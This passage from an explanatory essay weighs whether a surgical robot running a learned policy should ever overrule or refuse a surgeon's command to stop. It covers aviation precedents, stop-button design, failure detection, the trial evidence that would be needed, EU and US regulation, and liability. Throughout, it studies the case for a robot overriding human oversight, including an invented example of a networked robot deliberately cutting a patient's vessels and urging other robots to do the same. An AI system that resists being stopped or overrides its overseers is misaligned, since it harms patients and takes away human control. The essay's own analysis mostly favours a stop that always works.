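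On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric controls for the tail and landed safely. In its 2019 report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor, along with mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction.

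On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the resulting crash killed 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines how to disable MCAS, and the crew used the correct switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the electric controls, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 report. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the aircraft differently. Even if the board is right, a cutoff that works only when pilots diagnose the fault quickly and control their speed is a poor safeguard.

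Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two angle-of-attack sensors and switch off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

### Would an unorthodox dissection qualify?

Most of these systems address a narrow danger with a rule that engineers can test, act briefly when people have little time to respond, and leave the operator some way out. So few cases can't prove that these features made the systems safe, but MCAS shows what can happen when some are missing. A surgical robot that used a learned policy to choose an unorthodox dissection would lack most of them:

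| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built | Unorthodox dissection by a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hitting the ground | Too steep an angle to the airflow | Many possible complications, some of which appear days later |
| Basis for acting | Predicted path and terrain map | One sensor | Camera images, perhaps forces, and records of other patients |
| Duration | Seconds | About ten seconds, repeatedly | Minutes, with permanent cuts |
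| Time for a person to respond | Almost none | Short, and shorter with each repetition | Often enough to pause, except during events such as bleeding |
| Way to cancel | Pilot override | Switches that did not always allow recovery | Depends on the design |

The aircraft systems prevent particular events, so their designers did not have to decide which of several good ways to fly was best. The approach Hodson's robot takes is supposed to be the best one, which is much harder to establish. A robot that refused to cut an artery the surgeon had marked would be closer to Auto GCAS, because it would prevent an agreed harm.

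A complicated rule can still be acceptable. ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, selects its instructions from a table that engineers optimised using a statistical model of air traffic. This resembles outcome-based learning, but EUROCONTROL notes that ACAS Xa always produces the same output from the same inputs, and its instructions are limited to a small set of climbs, descents and similar manoeuvres. Engineers also know much more about how an aircraft will move than about how inflamed tissue will tear. MCAS had a simpler rule than TCAS or ACAS Xa, but it failed because it relied on a single measurement that could be wrong.

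Robots that choose their own cuts have had far less testing. Lu and colleagues trained a policy on 21 knee replacements and tested it on a model of a knee, where its success rate averaged 86% across seven trials. Their software also blocks certain actions, such as cutting before the saw is properly aligned. Engineers could verify a restriction like that separately, even if they could not verify every choice the policy makes. Verifying the restriction would justify letting it block a cut, but would not justify letting the policy make a cut over the surgeon's objection.

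A brief intervention is also less reassuring in surgery. A pilot can return to the assigned altitude after a needless TCAS climb, but a surgeon may be unable to repair a duct that a robot cut in one second. Most dissections also lack the time pressure that justifies Auto GCAS. The robot can stop while the team looks again, unless something such as bleeding makes stopping risky.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS offers the best argument for letting the robot overrule a surgeon, because pilots must obey it even when they think they can see that the other aircraft is no threat. EUROCONTROL warns that they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Surgeons make a similar mistake when they confuse one bile duct with another, so an alarmed surgeon's view of the anatomy shouldn't automatically prevail. But TCAS measures distance and altitude without relying on the pilot's eyes, whereas an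 image that misleads the surgeon could also mislead a robot using the same camera. Another reason to obey TCAS is that the other pilot may already be carrying out the matching half of the manoeuvre, and a dissection has no counterpart to that.

The haptic boundary is the closest precedent because it already restrains surgeons, but it does not allow a robot to choose a different operation. It could support the robot's side in Hodson's dispute only if the surgeon had approved the unorthodox dissection in advance, and even then the surgeon could stop using the robot.

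## How could authority be divided in the operating theatre, and what would have to be tested?

Advance approval is one of several options between letting the surgeon always override the robot and letting the robot always refuse. These options work only if surgeons have enough time and information to use the authority they still have.

### When control is more than a formality

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) borrows an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign organisation, argued in 2013 that people do not meaningfully control a weapon if they just press a fire button whenever a light comes on. The paper applies the same test to surgery, where a surgeon who approves a robot's action without the time or the reasons to judge it does not meaningfully control the robot.

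The demands on the surgeon depend on the robot's level of autonomy. At level 1, the surgeon must be able to override the robot's corrections, and must check them more often if the software learned for itself where to set its boundaries. At level 2, the surgeon watches the robot perform a task, which takes more vigilance in soft tissue than in bone because soft tissue changes less predictably. At level 3, the surgeon has to understand why the robot proposes a plan and compare it with the alternatives in the time available. Ficuciello and colleagues end their analysis at level 3 and cite Hodson's essay as an example of debate about robots that are still technologically distant.

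They also point out that automating the stitching of tiny blood vessels would let less expert surgeons offer the operation, but perhaps only experts could supervise it properly. The same difficulty applies to Hodson's robot.

Jones and Bramstedt (2026) take a stricter view in *The Bot is Up!*. Their HOT-Bot framework has three parts: Humane, which includes safety, privacy and fairness; Oversight, which means the surgeon can always override or stop the robot and remains accountable; and Transparency about what the AI does. They rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act to prevent harm before it occurs.

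Jones and Bramstedt illustrate their HOT-Bot framework with two invented cases. In one, a robot misses a treatable cancer with no surgeon involved. In the other, a networked robot deliberately cuts the main vessels to a patient's leg and encourages robots elsewhere to do the same. The second case is a better argument for physical limits on what the robot can do than for relying on a watching surgeon, who might not react before the cut. Jones and Bramstedt describe HOT-Bot as an ethical scaffold, not a set of engineering solutions, so it does not settle what should happen when stopping would itself injure the patient.

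### Five ways to share authority

The manufacturer could disclose each known way the robot departs from accepted practice, with the evidence for it, and let the surgeon approve or reject it before surgery. The surgeon could then read the trials and consider any disagreement about technique without taking time during the operation. But advance approval cannot cover a move that the robot first chooses during surgery, and a surgeon who faces a long list may approve it unread. Approving a technique also does not show that the robot is applying it to the right structure. In the kidney experiments by Kilmer and colleagues, supervisors sometimes rejected plans when the robot's model of the anatomy differed substantially from what they saw because the software had failed to separate the kidney cleanly from its background.

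Before a move that nobody foresaw, the robot could pause and give its reason and evidence. This might take 10 seconds to a minute (an assumed figure), and the operation must be in a state where it is safe to wait. It would be most useful for the robot to state which structure it has identified and what it is about to do to it, because the surgeon can check that against the picture. However, explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Ficuciello and colleagues expect explanations to become a more pressing problem as robots learn from robots' strategies and results instead of from surgeons' strategies.

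A second surgeon, consulted remotely, could help when the first has misread the anatomy and become committed to the mistake. Suppose the second surgeon has the same 90% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate as the surgeon in the earlier example. If the second surgeon is also alarmed, the probability of harm rises from 8.4% to 29%, and if not, it falls to about 1%. These figures hold only if the two surgeons err independently, which is doubtful when both see the same misleading image. The hospital could reduce this problem by asking the second surgeon to name the structures before hearing about the dispute. Finding and briefing someone would probably take several minutes, which is too long when an artery is bleeding, and the connection could fail.

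The robot's permissions could instead depend on how easily the team can reverse each step. The robot might move its camera freely, pull tissue aside unless the surgeon objects, and wait for approval before it cuts or clips anything. The surgeon could then concentrate on the few irreversible actions. Approval took about a minute when supervisors of the kidney robot asked for a new plan, while reversible steps would need no extra time. But the robot has to know which step it is on, and Yee and colleagues' software usually got this wrong in rabbits. A safer design would keep the cutting current off until the surgeon enables it, whatever step the software detects. A series of reversible movements can also lead to a position that the surgeon has no good way to reverse.

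Finally, the robot might finish a short action, such as closing a clip on a bleeding vessel, before it yields to the surgeon. This takes only a few seconds and avoids the harm of stopping halfway. Strictly, the robot is still overruling the surgeon, even if the surgeon accepted the rule beforehand, and it could finish closing the wrong vessel. It should therefore be allowed to finish only a short list of actions, each with a limit on time and force, and should halt if it exceeds either limit.

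Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a robot should perhaps act without the surgeon's permission in some emergencies, such as severe bleeding from an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), because it might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy", place it between levels 3 and 4, and said in 2019 that no robot had it. The argument is sound if the robot is faster and correctly recognises the emergency, but it does not apply to a dissection that can wait.

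### Stopping the robot without judging its technique

All five arrangements are compatible with a stop button that always works. The robot's data may help settle which technique is best, but pressing stop only halts the instruments. The surgeon can let the robot resume the same move once the team has looked again.

The stop control has to work when the learned policy is wrong, so it should not pass through that policy. A surgeon can correct the gallbladder robot in *SRT-H* by speaking to it, but the learned policy still has to turn the words into movement. *ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a research robot with a more independent stop. Its software accepts targets for the instruments from a surgeon's hand controls, a learned policy or a script. The stop button bypasses that software and acts through a safety relay on the controllers of all three arms.

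When someone presses the button, the arms slow to a halt and hold their position with the motors still on. They can move again only after a separate reset. Ge and colleagues pressed the button ten times at each of several speeds. The instrument travelled another 0.7 millimetres when it had been moving at 10 millimetres a second, and 7.8 millimetres at 100. Once stopped, it drifted by no more than 0.014 millimetres. The hardware responds much faster than the surgeon. If a surgeon takes two seconds to react, an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second travels 20 millimetres before the arms begin to slow.

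Cutting the power to stop a surgical robot could be unsafe, because its arm may sag or lose its grip. Similarly, a walking factory robot would collapse without power, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state for such robots as standing still in balance.

Another approach is to apply the brakes whenever the software stops sending a regular signal. The RAVEN II research robot works this way, so it halts if its computer crashes. But *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* reports that the robot's hardware does not check for unsafe motor commands and that its safety controller gets no feedback from the brakes. Software that is running but mistaken could therefore send unsafe commands while still sending the signal, and the safety controller could not confirm that the brakes had engaged.

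What the robot should do with its instruments after a stop depends on what they are touching. The responses in this table are illustrative, and engineers would have to test them for each operation:

| When the stop arrives | Movement | Grip | Cutting current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of tissue | Hold still | Unchanged | Off |
| Halfway through a cut | Hold still | Keep hold of any tissue pulled aside | Off |
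| Gripping a bleeding vessel | Hold still | Keep gripping | Off |
| Pressing hard into an organ | Ease back until the force falls, then hold | Unchanged | Off |

Holding still is usually the best default because it leaves the surgeon the most options. Opening the jaws could release a bleeding vessel, and withdrawing could drag a needle through tissue, so release and withdrawal should be separate commands. The electrosurgical current needs its own cut-off because a motionless electrode can keep burning the same spot. The stop button on Ge and colleagues' robot does not switch off the electrosurgical unit, which has its own power switch.

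A stop button is harder to design if the robot is allowed to finish placing a clip after the surgeon presses it. The first press could let the robot complete an action on the approved list, and a second press could halt it immediately. The surgeon would then have to remember the difference while alarmed, so the hospital should test the design with surgeons who are not expecting an emergency.

### Can the robot recognise an unfamiliar case?

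Jones and Bramstedt want a robot to alert the surgeon when it cannot determine what to do. The surgeon would then have less monitoring to do. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) point out that a supervisor who has to decide when to intervene must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next.

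One method is to train several policies on the same demonstrations from different starting points and measure how much they disagree:

*D*(*s*) = (1/*M*) × Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ(*s*) − *ā*(*s*)|²

Here *M* is the number of policies, *a*ᵢ(*s*) is the action that policy *i* chooses in situation *s*, and *ā*(*s*) is the average of those actions. The policies tend to agree in situations like those in the demonstrations and to disagree elsewhere. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of disagreement to decide when a simulated suturing robot should return control to the surgeon.

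A second safeguard, in case the first fails, is a filter that changes any commanded movement that would take the instrument outside limits set by engineers, such as a pull on the needle that would tear the wound. The filter can stay on while the surgeon operates by hand. It would then give software a narrow power to restrain the surgeon, like the haptic boundary around a knee.

Policies that learned from the same demonstrations can also agree on the same mistake. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Thompson and colleagues' method with three policies, and it detected only 32% of failures. The paper's own method, which did much better, learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after a given series of movements, then raises an alarm when the real image is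 too improbable.

Huang and colleagues tested it on picking up a needle, placing a ring over a post, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube. With a camera on the instrument's wrist, it detected 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2% of failures. Many surgical robots may have a view closer to the fixed one, since clinical camera positions vary.

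The researchers had deliberately caused 230 of the failures. On the 90 that occurred naturally, detection fell to 87.8% with the wrist camera and 20% with the fixed one. False alarms would also add up over an operation. If each of 17 tasks independently had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about a third of operations would have at least one.

Alarms from the wrist camera came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, but the delay rose to 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. Kilmer and colleagues' robot cut at 2 millimetres a second. At that speed, a tool would travel almost 7 millimetres in 3.4 seconds, enough to cross the 6-millimetre margin around a tumour.

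The method has a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms but not missed failures. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score recorded across 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is like the others, it has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold and triggering a false alarm. The guarantee no longer holds if the new patient differs from the cases used to set the threshold.

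Detecting unfamiliar cases is also a poor way to judge unorthodox moves. A detector trained on accepted practice may flag a good technique because it is new, and miss a familiar movement aimed at the wrong duct. An alarm from the detector is still a good reason to pause, but when the surgeon raises a concern, the lack of an alarm is only a weak reason to dismiss it.

### What would justify refusing a stop?

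Before allowing a robot to refuse a surgeon's command to stop, investigators would need to know how often its refusals would harm patients. They cannot learn this from a log of surgeons' past overrides, because nobody sees what would have happened if the robot had continued. Suppose surgeons stop a robot 1,000 times and none of the patients is injured. The log would look the same whether the surgeons had prevented 1,000 injuries or interrupted 1,000 harmless moves.

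Expert reviewers could watch the recording of each operation up to the stop, without knowing who raised the alarm or how the patient fared. They can settle some factual disputes. For example, if an X-ray taken after the stop shows that the robot was about to cut the common bile duct, the surgeon was right. Disputes about technique are harder, because reviewers may mark down a move for being unfamiliar, and the image that misled the surgeon may mislead them too. The manufacturer should not count undecided cases in the robot's favour. The review exposes patients to little risk beyond a loss of privacy.

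A simulator could show what might have happened after a disputed move. NVIDIA (2026) describes Cosmos-H-Dreams, which generates about 160 video frames a second in response to a robot's movements. NVIDIA's engineers trained it on successes and on failures, including dropped needles and unsuccessful knots, which makes it more suitable for testing disputed moves than a simulator trained only on good surgery. However, the released version covers only suturing on a tabletop, and NVIDIA still lists agreement between simulated and real results as something to evaluate. Its results would not justify giving a robot authority over bleeding tissue.

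Physical models offer a partial alternative. Kilmer and colleagues cast several copies of each gel kidney, so researchers could carry out a rejected plan on one copy and the supervisor's preferred plan on another. They would see both outcomes, but two partly cut kidneys would never match exactly, and neither would bleed.

In silent running, the robot's software receives the live images and records what it would do while a surgeon performs the operation. This could show how often the two disagree on real patients. But once they disagree, the operation follows the surgeon's choice, so the result of the robot's choice remains unknown. Silent running also would not reproduce alarms, because the surgeon never sees the robot move. If the software correctly detects that the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct, researchers could not ethically keep it silent. They would need a rule for warning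 the surgeon, and each warning would change the operation they were trying to observe.

Random assignment is the best way to compare outcomes, but it is also the hardest to justify here. After each alarm, investigators could randomly decide whether the robot obeys the surgeon or refuses. In the earlier example, 8.4% of alarms were right, so 3,000 refusals would include about 250 harmful moves. No ethics committee should accept that when the team could safely pause instead.

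A more acceptable trial would assign patients before surgery to one of two arrangements, both of which keep an independent stop. For example, when told to stop, the robot would halt immediately in one group and finish closing a clip first in the other. Researchers would start with animals and move to consenting patients only if experts were unsure which arrangement was safer. As in the B-06 trial, they would count every patient in the group originally assigned. The results could support letting the robot finish a clip, but they would provide no evidence about letting it refuse a stop during dissection.

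### Counting to 3,000

Suppose investigators find a sound way to judge each disagreement and observe no harmful refusals in *n* cases. If the true rate of harmful refusals is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that fewer than one refusal in 1,000 is harmful, investigators therefore need 3,000 disagreements without a harmful refusal. If one operation in 50 produces a disagreement, that takes 150,000 operations. The disagreement rate and the fleet size in this table are assumed:

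| Rate to rule out | Disagreements with no harmful refusal | Operations | Time for a fleet doing 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 | About 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500,000 | 15 years |

Even a good robot could easily fail this test. If one refusal in 2,000 were harmful, half the permitted rate, the robot would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 disagreements without a harmful refusal. A single harmful refusal would raise the number of disagreements required to about 4,740.

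Whether one in 1,000 is low enough depends on how serious the harm is. On the earlier scale, a good unorthodox move gains 1 and a harmful one loses *L*. If stopping loses nothing, refusing a stop at that rate is worthwhile only if *L* is below 999. *L* could be higher than that if the harm is a serious injury and the gain is a few minutes saved.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If one disagreement in ten concerns a bleeding vessel, 3,000 disagreements include only 300 about bleeding, which is enough to rule out only rates above one in 100 for that step. Many disagreements from one hospital may involve the same camera fault or the same cautious surgeon, so they provide less information than the independent cases the formula requires.

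A software update may restart the count because the evidence concerns the old policy. The new policy may disagree with surgeons in different cases or make new mistakes in the old ones. Even retraining Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policies on the same data changed most of the treatment choices. If a manufacturer updates its robots every month, a fleet doing 100,000 operations a year will produce about 167 disagreements for each version. Even if none of those led to a harmful refusal, they could rule out only harmful refusal rates above 1.8% of disagreements.

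An update should not always invalidate the robot's whole record. A change to the screen layout might leave the policy untouched, though it could affect how quickly surgeons notice danger. If the policy changes, engineers could replay the recorded disagreements and keep those in which the old and new versions choose the same action throughout. Investigators would need new evidence for the rest, because the recording no longer shows what would happen after the choices differ. A manufacturer that wants its robot to refuse a surgeon's commands to stop might therefore have to freeze that part of the software for years, without improvements from the pooled data.

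## What do the law, the profession and patients require?

A robot that can refuse a surgeon's command to stop would need a regulator's approval before it could be used in an operating theatre, even if there were good evidence that it could refuse safely. The European Union already has a rule on this.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that an AI medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess it under the EU's device rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that only a narrow group of devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside this definition. A robot that decides where to cut would not be in that group,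 so it would be high-risk.

High-risk systems must comply with Article 14, on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. But the manufacturer has to provide these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a manufacturer that wanted its robot to refuse a stop would have to rely on those words.

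A robot that finishes closing a clip on a bleeding vessel before it yields may satisfy Article 14, even if the stop takes effect two seconds late, because an instrument halfway through the closure is not in a safe state. The case for delay is much weaker in a dissection, which the robot can usually pause without adding danger. The manufacturer could still argue that a stop is disproportionate if surgeons' stops injure more patients than they protect, because under Article 14 the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. However, the article also requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's autonomy, which suggests that people need stronger powers over a robot that decides more for itself. A robot that refused to stop a dissection because its record was better than the surgeon's would very probably fail to comply.

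Hodson's robot might comply with the stop-button requirement, since it only tells the surgeon to step away and its controls may still work. It would have more trouble meeting the requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, because its message encourages the surgeon to defer. Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If surgeons lose their skills as Hodson predicts, hospitals may struggle to find anyone who qualifies.

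These duties do not bind surgical robots yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. Robots already on the market by then get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. The EU's device rules already require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, so an assessor could ask now why a surgeon should not be able to stop the robot.

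The oversight duties could also change before they take effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the AI Act's list of regulated products. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted further legislation. In May 2026, however, negotiators on the Digital Omnibus decided to keep medical devices under the full AI Act, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded that the Commission's change would not happen.

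That conclusion now looks premature, because the reform of the device rules is a separate bill. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the bill on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, and it asks the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants to exempt some product updates from full reassessment, which could matter a great deal for a robot whose policy changes often. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiating with the member states.

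Health Action International had objected to similar amendments in March, in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It argued that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that go with it, because the replacement safeguards would depend on future legislation with no guaranteed date or scope. That worry is reasonable for the stop button, which Article 14 explicitly requires but a later rule might not. However, Gleiss Lutz points out that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing the new rules. The health committee also wants hospitals to have rules on the human oversight of high-risk devices. Murovec, a lawyer at Osborne Clarke in Brussels, expects that manufacturers may have to document how they built in human oversight and make the clinician's role clear in instructions and training materials.

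### The American approach

The FDA has no general rule like Article 14. It assesses separately whether each device is safe and effective for its intended use. In its public guidance on computer-assisted surgery, the FDA says that robotically assisted devices are not really robots, because they cannot perform surgery without direct human control. This describes da Vinci well, but it poorly describes the bone-milling machines that Lee and colleagues placed at level 3.

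Most surgical robots reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device can use different technology only if the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A robot that could refuse a command to stop would almost certainly raise such questions, since Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot with even level 4 autonomy. Its manufacturer would probably have to use a more demanding route, either De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. In both, the FDA would weigh the benefits of refusal against its risks.

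No American rule forbids such a robot outright, so in principle the FDA could approve one that the EU would reject. But the manufacturer would need convincing evidence that refusing a surgeon's command to stop protects patients, and the only ways to collect it are slow or hard to justify ethically. Approval is much easier to imagine for a robot that refuses only to finish closing a clip, because the manufacturer would have to test only that one action.

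The FDA can also approve software changes in advance through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. A plan might cover retraining a policy on new recordings so that it recognises the bile duct more accurately. It would be a poor way to give the robot the power to refuse the surgeon, because that changes the surgeon's role and not just the robot's accuracy.

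### What surgeons say about responsibility

The American College of Surgeons published an essay on AI by the trauma surgeon Lenworth Jacobs in June 2026, with a disclaimer that the opinions are his own and not necessarily the College's. Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable when an AI system harms a patient, and wants this settled beforehand. He calls for standards like those the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced in the last century. He does not say who should prevail when a surgeon and a robot disagree. His statement that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 conflicts with the FDA records Lee and colleagues examined.

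Another surgeon, a focus group participant quoted in *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), is more definite, saying that responsibility ultimately falls on the surgeon's shoulders. Congdon, an intensive care nurse and journalist, agrees that the surgeon in the room should probably make the final decision. The surgeon's remark matches the law as most surgeons have known it, since a conventional robot only moves as the surgeon directs, though one surgeon's view may not represent the profession's.

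Surgeons have less influence over the rules than this responsibility might suggest. Congdon also quotes a 2026 *JAMA* article that calls surgeons' involvement in governing AI "scattered" and says many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators. Technology companies and hospital managers, by contrast, are always represented. If that continues, surgeons could be held responsible for other people's decisions about stop controls and software updates.

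The main argument against leaving responsibility with surgeons is that responsibility should follow actual control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to absorb the force of a crash. A surgeon could easily be in this position if they were observing the robot and had two seconds to react to a cut chosen by the manufacturer's software.

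Yang and colleagues suggested that human oversight shrinks as robots become more autonomous. In *A human in the loop in surgery automation* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues reply that surgeons will perform less of the operation but oversee more of it. They also warn against placing a disproportionate burden on any one party. These two points can conflict, because the more oversight the surgeon has to do, the easier it becomes to blame the surgeon for whatever the robot does.

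The argument from control is persuasive, but it does not entirely excuse a surgeon who has a working stop button, a clear view and enough time to stop a dangerous move. If the robot overrides the stop, the surgeon no longer has control, and the manufacturer that designed it to do so should answer for what follows. Surgeons who say that responsibility stays with them therefore have a strong reason to insist on a stop that always works.

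### Who pays when the result is bad?

Courts usually treat injuries from surgical robots as grounds for a product liability claim against the manufacturer if the machine broke down, or a malpractice claim if the surgeon was careless. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* that when a patient is injured and nobody reports a breakdown, the blame shifts to the surgeon almost automatically. An injury caused by a robot's unorthodox move could fit neither category, because the robot would be working as designed and the surgeon would not have touched the instruments.

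In most malpractice claims, the patient has to show that the surgeon's care was below a reasonable standard and that this caused an injury. Applied to a disagreement with a robot, this gives four cases:

| What the surgeon does | Result | Likely claim against the surgeon | Likely claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the robot | Good | None | None |
| Overrides the robot | Bad | The surgeon abandoned a move with a better record | Weak, unless the robot had already caused damage or made the takeover harder |
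| Lets the robot continue | Good | None, unless the patient had not consented to the technique | None |
| Lets the robot continue | Bad | The surgeon watched a departure from accepted practice and did not stop it | The robot's design was defective |

When the result is good, nobody has a reason to sue, but the surgeon gets no credit. The patient may never learn that an override prevented an injury.

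When the surgeon overrides the robot and the result is bad, the decision may be easier to defend than Hodson expects, because the patient would have trouble proving the case. Return to the hypothetical technique that halves bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%, and suppose that the surgeon stops the robot, goes back to the customary technique and injures the duct. If the new technique never injures a patient whom the customary one would have spared, the chance that the robot would have avoided this injury is:

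1 − 0.15 / 0.3 = 50%

American civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. On these statistics alone, the patient's claim would narrowly fail. If the technique cut the rate to 0.1%, the probability would be 67% and the claim would have a better chance. The surgeon could also point to evidence specific to this patient, such as bleeding that the robot had not detected.

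When the surgeon lets the robot continue and the result is bad, the manufacturer and the surgeon can blame each other in court. The manufacturer will say that the surgeon had a stop button, and the surgeon will say that the robot chose the move. A robot that records everything could make the surgeon's position worse. If the surgeon said that the move looked dangerous but did nothing, the recording is evidence that the surgeon saw the risk. Surgeons might learn to keep their doubts to themselves, which would deprive investigators of warnings they need to study.

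As long as the surgeon can stop the robot, the manufacturer can share the blame or escape it, but it loses that defence if the robot can refuse to stop. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep the surgeon in charge, at least on paper. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too technically complex for the injured person to prove. This should make it easier for patients to sue the manufacturer of a robot whose decision-making nobody can inspect.

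### What jurors make of it

A surgeon's incentives also depend on whom a jury is likely to blame. Suppose that a surgeon cares only about avoiding lawsuits, and that 2% of patients are harmed if the surgeon stops the robot and returns to the usual technique. Let *b*ₛ be the chance that such a harm leads to a successful claim, and *b*ᵣ the chance of a successful claim if the harm comes from letting the robot continue. The surgeon will stop the robot when the probability that its move is harmful is greater than:

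2% × *b*ₛ / *b*ᵣ

In the earlier example, the probability of harm after an alarm was 8.4%. If jurors were five times as likely to blame a surgeon who stopped the robot, the threshold would be 10%, and the surgeon would let the robot continue despite the alarm. If they were instead five times as likely to blame a surgeon who let it continue, the threshold would be 0.4%, and the surgeon would stop it even when harm was very unlikely. Neither surgeon would be choosing what was best for the patient. These figures are assumed, and a jury's real preferences might be much less lopsided.

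Experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence of people's preferences, although they concern doctors who receive advice from AI, not surgeons who watch robots. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, participants did not show similar leniency towards physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment.

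An unorthodox move by the robot is closest to the non-standard advice. The result suggests that a surgeon who stopped the robot and returned to accepted practice could not count on jurors' sympathy, but it gives little sign that jurors would strongly favour deferring to the robot. This might change if good trials made the robot's technique accepted practice, because stopping the robot would then look like rejecting standard advice.

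A later experiment suggests a greater legal danger in disagreeing with a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. Participants were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. A jury judging a robot's unorthodox move would likewise need to know how often the robot was wrong in similar disputes, as well as its average record.

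The comparison with radiology is imperfect, because jurors would have less reason to conclude that a surgeon who stopped a robot had ignored a correct warning. Once a patient turns out to have a brain bleed, everyone can see that the AI was right, but after a surgeon stops a robot, nobody sees how its move would have ended. A physician who accepts an AI's advice also still gives the treatment, while a surgeon observing a robot can defer by doing nothing. Jurors might excuse the surgeon for not acting, or they might ask why the hospital had a surgeon there.

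In a 2022 paper, the Leiden researchers propose settling more of this before the operation with "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that traders use to agree who bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. For instance, a hospital and a manufacturer could agree that the manufacturer pays for injuries during any action the robot is allowed to finish after a stop, and that the hospital pays if it failed to train the observing surgeon. Such an agreement would reduce the surgeon's fear of being blamed for a sensible override. It would not bind the patient, who could still sue anyone the law allows, so the hospital would need insurance that also covered the surgeon.

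### What the patient would have to know

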